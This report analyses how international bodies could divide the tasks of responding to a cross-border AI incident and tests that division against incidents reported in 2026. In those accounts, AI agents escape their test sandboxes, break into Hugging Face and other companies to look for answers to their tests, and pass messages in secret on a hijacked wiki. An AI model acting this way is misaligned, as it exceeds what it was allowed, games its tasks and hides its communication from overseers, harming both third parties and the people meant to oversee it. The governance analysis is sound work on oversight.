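# Dividing responsibility among international bodies when an AI incident crosses borders

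## The tasks in a cross-border response and the bodies that could take them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Many incidents stay within one country, where police, courts or regulators deal with them, but others cross borders. For example, a company in one country can sell access to a model to a customer in a second, who runs it on rented servers in a third, and the people harmed may live in twenty more. Each government then has legal power over its own part of the event and little over the rest.

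The term "international bodies" here covers intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO), supranational regulators such as the EU AI Office, and standing networks of national authorities. Several of them could plausibly claim part of the response to a serious AI incident, meaning one whose harm is severe or could quickly become so, and no treaty puts any one of them in charge. Governments have faced the same problem with reactor accidents, epidemics, piracy and failing banks, and in some of those fields they agreed in advance who should be contacted first. They have settled very little for AI. Dividing the work starts with listing the jobs that somebody has to do and the bodies that could do them.

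### Terms

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on whether they include near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, counts an event only once it has led to consequences such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, lists similar harms but uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to them. A definition that includes near misses works better for deciding how to respond, because an agent that has escaped its test environment needs a response before it has hurt anybody. Under that definition, a hospital model that recommends a lethal dose has caused an AI incident even if a nurse catches the error.

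Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as when an extortion gang has a model write its malware. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator authorised, in a way they cannot promptly stop, as when an agent copies itself to servers that its operator cannot reach. The difference affects who should respond. Police should be involved early in a misuse case because there is a culprit. In a loss of control there may be no culprit, and the people who know most about the system work for the developer, which also has reasons to play the event down. Responders may well not know in the first hours which of the two they are dealing with, and an event can be both, for example if thieves steal an agent and it then goes further than they wanted.

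A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that its members or founding law have given it.

- Overlap: two or more bodies share members, mandates or both, so that each could claim or decline the same task. If somebody releases a poison that a model helped to design, the WHO and the chemical weapons inspectors both have grounds to respond.
- Gap: a necessary task that no body performs, or that none performs in time. An agent is draining accounts in one region, and nobody warns the banks in the next.
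- Duplication: several bodies perform the same task without adding reliability, or get in each other's way. Five agencies send the developer five different questionnaires on the same night.
- Blame-shifting: a body, government or company presents a failure as another's responsibility. The developer points to the cloud provider, which points to the customer.

Of the four, only overlap can be helpful, because when two bodies watch for the same signal, one may catch it if the other misses it.

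### Ten tasks

In an emergency, officials mostly use the mechanisms they already have. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. It also looked at past crises, including the 2008 financial crash, COVID-19 and the 2017 WannaCry malware outbreak, and concluded that such events tend to activate existing mechanisms more often than they produce new ones. If that is right, a task that has not been assigned to any body before an AI incident will probably remain unassigned during it.

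Suppose that an AI agent starts breaking into hospital networks in several countries. A full response would involve roughly the following, in this order.

1. Detect. Someone notices, either at the developer, whose logs may contain the agent's activity, or at a hospital where the screens have gone blank. Most AI systems run on private infrastructure that no authority can see into.
2. Report. Whoever noticed tells an authority, and that authority tells its counterparts abroad. The second step is the one that most often has no legal basis for AI.
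3. Judge severity. Technical staff work out how many systems the agent has reached, how fast it is moving and whether it could get worse. They need access to the model or its logs to do this well.
4. Declare. An official with recognised standing states that the event is an international emergency. In other fields such a declaration can release money, switch on special powers or simply get ministers out of bed.
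5. Choose a lead. Governments agree on a lead body, which coordinates the others on a task, with or without the power to command them.
6. Contain. The developer revokes the agent's access, cloud companies shut down the servers it runs on, and hospitals patch the holes it used. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, nobody can recall the copies, and most of the work moves to the servers and the victims.
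7. Warn the public. People need to know which hospitals are closed and which messages are fake, and they need the same account from each government.
8. Help victims. Engineers restore the hospitals' systems, some of them in countries with no response team of their own. Compensation comes later, if at all.
9. Investigate. Independent experts establish what happened and why.
10. Learn. Developers, regulators and hospitals elsewhere change what they do because of the findings.

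The tasks are listed in a logical order, but real events will not follow it. Containment cannot wait for a declaration, and investigators depend on somebody having saved the logs in the first hour. The tasks also require different assets. Containment requires technical or legal control over the system, public warning requires credibility, and investigation requires independence from everyone who might be at fault, including the regulator that approved the product. The World Internet Conference proposed that duties should follow each actor's actual control over models, interfaces and permissions, its access to information and its ability to respond. Under that rule no single body would take all ten tasks, so a workable arrangement has to coordinate several bodies.

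Most countries would enter such an arrangement with little preparation of their own. The same report assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The report also found marked weaknesses in emergency response, post-incident review, and cross-border exercises and exchange of risk information. The assessment could miss plans that governments keep secret, but such plans are of limited use in cross-border work because foreign counterparts have to know about them too.

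### The AI bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power over AI developers than any other international body. Under the EU's AI Act, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. They apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, but only within the European market, so a recall would not stop servers in the United States or China from running the model.

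The OECD runs an AI incidents and hazards monitor, which uses automated tools to collect events from news coverage and sort them by type of harm. Companies have no duty to report to it. Events enter the record after journalists have written about them, so the record is useful for finding patterns over the years but comes much too late to help contain an incident.

National AI safety and security institutes, the government teams that test advanced models, have had an international network since November 2024. It began with nine countries and the EU, and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. Chatham House judged it the most viable future home for cross-border rapid-response teams because the institutes already work together and have agreements with the leading developers that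 give them access other institutions lack. That reasoning is reasonable, but rapid response would be a new job for the network. Member governments would first have to widen its mandate, and its new name suggests they have been moving toward measurement instead.

The United Nations has three AI bodies, all of which provide information or host discussions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The UN says the panel's annual report provides impartial, evidence-based guidance on risks, opportunities and impacts. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that is based on General Assembly resolution 79/325, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. At the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety,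 red lines, capacity and transparency, according to the IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. The third body is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, a small part of the UN secretariat. Chatham House suggested that this office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which it could do without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, examined the plans as they stood in June 2026 and found that they specified a name, a host city and a purpose, but no budget, secretariat or voting rules. Its agenda centres on development, meaning wider access to AI and help for countries that lack the means to build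 or run it, so emergency response would be an addition. The organisation could still matter in an incident, since any sovereign state could join and some governments might accept a warning from Shanghai more readily than one from Brussels.

### Security and cyber bodies

The UN Security Council has the widest formal powers. Under the UN Charter, it can find that a situation threatens international peace and require every member state to act, and those states can give orders to companies on their territory. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and they include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. The Council is therefore of little use against a developer whose own government objects, though it could be powerful if the US and Chinese governments both felt threatened by the same system.

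The Council's members have at least discussed the subject, at a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, which an autonomous AI agent had attacked in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. The four disagree about a good deal. Delangue, for example, champions open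 models and is wary of what he called fear-based narratives. Their agreement on reporting suggests that it is the easiest of the ten tasks to win support for, but in Xinhua's account none of them named a body to receive the reports.

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, keeps cyber teams on standby to help a member under attack. It has the staff and secure communications that the AI bodies lack. But a Chinese ministry that might share technical details with a civilian agency is unlikely to share them with an opposing alliance.

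INTERPOL links the police forces of 196 countries through a secure network and a 24-hour command centre. Its own officers cannot arrest anyone. Its constitution also forbids it to take up political, military, religious or racial matters, which could keep it out of a case where the suspects work for a government. It is an obvious channel for ordinary criminal misuse of AI, but it has less to offer in a loss-of-control incident with no suspect.

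National computer emergency response teams are probably the most likely to encounter a serious AI incident first. They take reports of break-ins, trace them and help victims recover, and an AI agent forcing its way into a server looks at first like any other intruder. The teams know one another through regional networks and a worldwide association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), and they are used to swapping technical details without asking a foreign ministry. Their coverage is very uneven. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

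### Sector bodies

Four organisations outside the AI field have duties that an AI incident could set off, because their duties depend on the kind of harm, whether or not AI was involved. The WHO's International Health Regulations cover illness whatever its origin, so they would apply to an outbreak that began with a model's advice to a terrorist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives notifications of nuclear accidents that could spread radioactive material across a border, and would do so even if an AI agent had tampered with the reactor. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including a new one designed by a model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies, and Chatham House thought its crisis arrangements could extend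 to a financial shock caused by AI.

The existing sector bodies help least when an AI system escapes human control without causing the kinds of harm they handle. If an agent copies itself between data centres, steals computing time and resists removal, but doesn't poison anyone or crash a market, none of the four has a reason to act. The response falls to the cyber teams, who can clean infected machines but have no say over the model, and to the AI bodies, most of which have no emergency staff.

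### Powers, reports, staffing and membership

| Body | Can it compel a developer? | Does it receive incident reports? | Staff on call at all hours? | Are both the US and China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, from developers of the most capable models | The AI Act does not require it | No |
| OECD incident monitor | No | Collects them from the news | No | US only |
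| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No | No | No | US only |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | Experts from both, in a personal capacity |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No, it meets yearly | Open to both |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | No | No formal channel | No | Serves all UN members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed, June 2026) | No | Not specified | Not specified | Open to both; China leads |
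| UN Security Council | Only through orders to states | States can bring situations to it | Members keep a representative at headquarters at all times | Yes, both with a veto |
| NATO | No | Allies share cyber threats | Yes | US only |
| INTERPOL | No | Police messages about crimes | Yes | Yes |
| National computer emergency teams and FIRST | Depends on national law | Yes, from victims and companies at home | Many national teams | Both have teams in FIRST |
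| WHO | No | Yes, health events, from states | Yes | No, the US left in January 2026 |
| IAEA | No | Yes, nuclear accidents, from states | Yes | Yes |
| OPCW | No | Yes, alleged chemical attacks, from states | Sends a rapid-response team at a member's request | Yes |
| Financial Stability Board | No | No, members share assessments of risk | Its charter does not provide for it | Yes |

The EU AI Office is the only international body in the table that can act directly against a developer, but most frontier developers work in the United States and China, which are outside the EU. INTERPOL and the IAEA have duty officers overnight and include both countries as members, but INTERPOL deals with crime and the IAEA with radiation. None of the bodies combines a mandate for AI, a duty officer, and American and Chinese membership. A government official who learned at 3 a.m. that an AI agent was loose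 on foreign servers could call several of them, but would reach either a duty officer who works on something else or an office that is closed until morning.

The table does not include national governments, which hold most of the power to contain an incident. The home authority, meaning the regulator where the developer is based, can reach the developer's staff and servers. A host authority, meaning the regulator where the system operates or does harm, can usually only block the system locally. International bodies will therefore depend heavily on a few home governments for containment.

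### How the AI institutions relate to one another

Political scientists call a field like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed hierarchy among them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI governance already fitted this description, and they made measuring the complex a research priority.

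*The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper by Johannes Geith of Stockholm University, sets out four dimensions for measuring the institutions that govern AI: scale (how many there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far their members and subjects overlap) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others). Geith used a new dataset to follow the institutions from 2015 to 2024. The paper seems to be an early stage of the project that led to the main study, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*, which he produced with Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg in 2025. The three coded more than a hundred institutions for that study. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, it found that the field has no hierarchy and is centred on Europe, and that its institutions differ only weakly in function.

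The last of these findings, weak division by function, matters most in an emergency because it means that many institutions do similar things. That overlap may do no harm in quiet times, and Guey and colleagues cite earlier work by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who saw real benefits in competing forums because they can experiment and adapt. But during an incident it creates a risk of both duplication and gaps, since a hundred institutions can work on principles and standards while none is responsible for containment. Without a hierarchy, no institution has the authority to direct the others.

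However, the study is only indirect evidence of how officials would behave under pressure, because it classifies institutions by their formal roles and relations, and hardly any had faced a serious incident at the time. Its coverage also ends before the newest institutions appeared. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026), a handbook chapter, compares AI with other cross-border issues, and such comparisons are probably a better guide to how officials would behave.

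Guey and colleagues added newer bodies and a question that the Stockholm group had left out, namely what each institution is for. They took fifteen institutions and agreements and scored each from 0 to 5 on how much machinery it had. A body earned a point for having a published charter, another for a permanent staff, and further points for its own budget, for rules on voting and for a clear list of members. They also recorded who may join, and computed an index of orientation:

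orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is the emphasis a founding text places on that theme, scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so a negative total means that rights and safety dominate. The EU's AI Act scored −2 on orientation and the maximum of 5 on machinery. The network of institutes scored −1 and 3, the UN's Dialogue and panel (coded together) scored 0 and 3, and the proposed Chinese organisation scored +2 and 1.

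Across the set, the bodies that admit members by shared values leaned towards rights and safety, while those open to everybody put more weight on development. This is a concern for incident response because the institutions most concerned with AI going wrong leave out much of the world, including China. The scores rest on one team's reading of public documents, and the team noted that nobody had yet tested whether other coders would agree. No variable measured readiness for an emergency, and an established institution with a charter and a budget can still lack staff on duty at the weekend.

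### Proposals of November 2026

At a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Three days before the summit, Gill had explained that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries would use it to build up their national safety arrangements.

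Most of that list concerns the time before an incident. Guterres did argue that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). As reported, the plan does not cover who declares an emergency, who leads the response or who stops the system.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks there, and proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. Global Issues reported beforehand that the United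 States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were also expected. More capacity would help low-income countries, which have six response teams between them, detect incidents and help victims, but it would not settle which body is responsible for each task.

The most concrete idea about containment came from an interview with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. The interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Such a switch would let a small host country act without first persuading the developer's home government. It would work against a model that Barbadians were using, but it would not stop an agent attacking the bank from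 servers abroad.

A week later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported the aim of a G20 deal in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which the network of institutes does not. But it has no permanent secretariat, so even if the compact succeeds, another body would have to receive incident reports. Guterres, whose framework is due at about the same time, leaves office at the end of December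 2026, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

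## The AI incidents of 2026 and the authorities that responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. It was one of the first publicly known cases of AI agents attacking another company without anyone telling them to, and similar incidents came to light over the following weeks. Companies and outside researchers did most of the urgent work, and authorities mostly got involved later, by requesting documents. By contrast, when people used the chatbot Grok in January 2026 to make sexual images of others without their consent, governments acted within days, each under its own law.

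### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking problems to solve in an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that there had been forbidden access to the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

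The agents got into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face detected them itself in the following days, using a monitoring system that relies on AI to distinguish real attacks from routine activity. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name.

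At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. It thought an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, so it was treating a loss of control as misuse. The guess was reasonable, because its logs could show what the agents did but not who had started them.

Its investigators also tried to use commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but the models unexpectedly blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

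OpenAI's agents were meanwhile still active. From 13 July they had turned back to OpenAI's own network, but the company's security staff did not notice until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. OpenAI then began stopping the tests. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised from that reply that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly announced that its models were responsible.

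OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight and about its own product. Still, the earliest useful warning could probably only have come from inside the company, because nobody else could see the tests.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on 24 July neither company had yet published the exact date of the attack, and that those asking for more details included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. An authority that received no information privately from either company would have waited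 five weeks for that much detail.

### What the authorities did, by date

- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI later told Bloomberg that it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
- 20 or 21 July: OpenAI informs the European Commission. Officials there told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before going public, as Foo (2026) reported, and OpenAI had only made the connection on 20 July.
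- 21 July: The OECD's monitor logs the breach. The entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is partly AI-generated and classes the event as an incident because it had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.
- 23 July: The FBI declines to say whether OpenAI has told federal authorities, and the White House's cyber office has not answered the same question, according to Combs, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*
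- 3 August: Fifteen US state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records. They write that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, as Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, recounts.
- 20 August: Alabama, one of the fifteen, issues a subpoena for OpenAI's documents. Announcing it four days later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".
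- 24 August: The EU AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- Early September: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation. He follows it with a subpoena on 30 September.
- October: The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discloses that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have received requests.
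- Mid-October: The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirms that it has subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
- 4 December: Bloomberg reports that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

The first formal demand on this list came two weeks after OpenAI began shutting the tests down, so the authorities were dealing with a past event.

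The EU's requests are the only case here of an international body using legal power over a developer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. More than 30 companies, several of them Chinese, received requests, though some of the questions concerned copyright (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

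The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article dates the requests to the two companies to October. If that date is right, the EU was still trying to establish how far the harm had reached into its territory three months after the breach. In early December a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers a company's internal tests.

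The police response is much less clear. Hugging Face had reported a crime by an unknown attacker, and five days later the attacker turned out to be another company's experiment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was uncertain whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told KQED that the same acts by a foreign state would probably count as cyber-espionage and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. The damage is indeed the same whoever caused it, but criminal law usually depends on intent, and in a loss of control it is hard to say whose intent a prosecutor would have to prove.

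### Tasks that several authorities did, and tasks that none did

The table compares the Hugging Face case with the ten tasks of a full response. It is based on the companies' accounts and press coverage, so it would miss anything governments did confidentially.

| Task | Companies and outside experts | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | None |
| Report | Both companies | Several received reports, including police and the European Commission |
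| Judge severity | Both companies, with outside security firms | None during the attack |
| Declare an emergency | Nobody | None |
| Choose a lead | Nobody | None |
| Contain | Hugging Face on its systems, OpenAI on its own | None |
| Warn the public | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | None |
| Help victims | OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence | None |
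| Investigate | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Several: the EU AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission, Alabama and California |
| Learn | OpenAI tightened its testing and escalation rules | The European Commission is discussing planned changes with developers |

The lack of a lead body did limited harm this time because two companies controlled most of the relevant machines, wanted the agents gone, and were willing to talk to each other. Dealing with an agent this way would be much harder if it were spread across the servers of fifty companies in a dozen countries.

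Even so, the gap probably caused some delay. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unidentified AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI's agents kept moving through OpenAI's own network until the 19th. Only a limited number of developers had agents that capable. Nobody was responsible for contacting them, but a body with their contact details could have called each of them on the 16th and asked them to check whether any of their tests had reached the internet. OpenAI might have searched its logs and found nothing, or replied that its tests were sealed off, which its security staff seem to have believed, but asking would have taken little effort.

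Investigation had the opposite problem because the authorities' inquiries overlapped. By mid-October OpenAI faced questions from the EU, a federal agency and at least two states, and many of the same documents would answer all of them. Some of this overlap is useful. State attorneys general want to know whether the company misled consumers or exposed their data, while the AI Office is more interested in how it contains and tests its models. An investigator in Alabama may also pursue a point that officials in Brussels drop. The overlap becomes duplication if each office spends months reconstructing the same timeline and OpenAI's engineers have to explain it to each one separately.

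### Other incidents with AI agents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission said at the time that it was in contact with both developers, expected more information from them and would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have played no public part in the response to the Hugging Face incident, but it had its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet against real people and organisations. The team declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery.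 This is the only one of these cases in which a government body stopped the agents, and it could do so because it was running the test. AISI is also one of the institutes that governments might want to call on for help, so its own loss of control is awkward, but it gives AISI experience that few other public bodies have.

Two more OpenAI cases date from the spring, before the Hugging Face breach, but became public only in September. In one, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with the discovery. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown measurable harm.

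Reuters reported that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence because he is named and speaks for the body that would have received the report. Perhaps the two outlets meant different documents. Either way, if reporters in regular contact with the Commission cannot agree on whether a report exists, a regulator in another country would be unlikely to find out without asking Brussels directly.

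The other spring case concerned RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly.

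OpenAI also had to contact many organisations that were less badly affected. In an update on 28 July, it said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It was notifying the owners of those services directly, and its notices eventually went to more than 100 organisations. Direct notice is quick, and OpenAI knows better than anyone where its agents went, but an organisation that heard nothing had to trust that OpenAI had searched thoroughly.

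These are only the cases that drew attention. Dempsey cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour across the leading developers. Most were presumably minor. No authority could investigate them all, so somebody has to sort them, and at the moment the developers do most of that themselves.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and available on the social network X. Around the turn of the year, users had it make sexual images from ordinary photographs of women and children, and the images then spread on X. This was misuse because the users wanted those images, although xAI had released a product that made them on request.

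Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X. California's attorney general announced an investigation that week and on 16 January demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

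Each authority applied its own law, and none had power over the others. In late February, dozens of data protection authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, but the national cases were already well under way.

Governments could move this fast because anybody with an account on X could see the harm, and most of them already had laws against such images. Grok was also on sale in their countries, so they could block it without help from the United States, where xAI is based. In July, by contrast, blocking ChatGPT would not have stopped the agents running inside OpenAI.

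Because each country handled Grok separately, Indonesia's block did not help women in countries whose governments had not acted, and xAI had to answer several regulators with different demands and deadlines. But victims in the countries that acted first did not have to wait for the others to agree.

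## Why several responsible bodies can leave an incident unattended

In late March 2011, during the civil war in Libya, 72 people left Tripoli for Italy in a rubber dinghy. When they ran into trouble, the Italian coastguard alerted its Maltese counterpart, NATO and ships throughout the area, but nobody rescued them. The dinghy drifted for two weeks before washing up back in Libya. Only nine people survived.

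When responding to an incident is burdensome and one body's response would be enough, each body that knows about the incident has a reason to wait for another to act. Involving several bodies does help with some tasks, such as monitoring, because together they are less likely than a single body to miss a problem.

### The left-to-die boat

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, asked the Dutch parliamentarian Tineke Strik to find out what had happened. Her report, *Lives lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (Strik, 2012), drew on survivors' accounts, letters from governments and more than 40 recorded phone calls.

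On 27 March the passengers used a satellite phone to ring an Eritrean priest in Rome, who called the Italian coastguard's rescue coordination centre at 6.28 p.m. The satellite company gave the centre the boat's position, about 60 miles off Tripoli. At 7.54 p.m. the centre sent a distress alert to all ships in the Sicily Channel, and repeated it every four hours for ten days. It also phoned and faxed the rescue centre in Malta, faxed NATO's command in Naples, and informed Frontex, the EU's border agency.

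Each of them had a reason not to launch a rescue. Coastal states divide the sea into zones, and each state's centre coordinates rescues in its own zone. The dinghy was in Libya's zone, but the centre in Tripoli was not answering Rome. Rome's staff considered the boat outside their responsibility and had as many as 25 other incidents to handle in a day. The Maltese thought Rome was responsible because Rome had heard first, and Rome had not asked them to launch anything. NATO officials told Strik that the fax was not in the standard format for a distress call and asked only for reports of sightings. Strik replied that the messages were clear enough to require action, and that anyone in doubt could have asked Rome.

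According to a NATO letter published in *The “left-to-die boat”* (Strik, 2014), NATO's watch staff in Naples forwarded the message as a routine matter to the Italian ship commanding the vessels at sea, and did not ask for an acknowledgement. Italy confirmed that this ship had relayed the message, but Spain insisted that its frigate *Méndez Núñez* never received it. The frigate was 11 miles from the dinghy according to one of the recorded calls, or 24 according to NATO. According to the NATO letter, a helicopter from the frigate searched the next morning and found nothing.

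The survivors also described a military helicopter whose crew lowered water and biscuits and signalled that they would return, but never did. Around the tenth day, they said, a large warship came close enough for them to see its crew taking photographs, then sailed away. No government has acknowledged either encounter.

Most of those involved forwarded a message, checked a position or, in the helicopter crew's case, dropped some supplies. These were all easier than a rescue, which meant sending a ship and finding a port that would take the passengers. Italy and Malta had long disputed where to land rescued people, and ships had waited for days with survivors on board while governments argued.

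Strik then spent two years asking who had been where. NATO and its member states each referred her to the other. The survivors filed complaints in Italy, France, Spain and Belgium, but ten years after the deaths no court had held anyone responsible, according to Migreurop's *The ‘Left-To-Die boat’* (2021).

Governments had agreed in advance who should lead, since the zones gave the case to Tripoli. Under guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, the first centre to hear of a case must coordinate it until another centre takes over, so the fallback would have been Rome. But the guidelines are not binding, and the treaty behind the zones did not cover a state whose rescue centre had stopped working.

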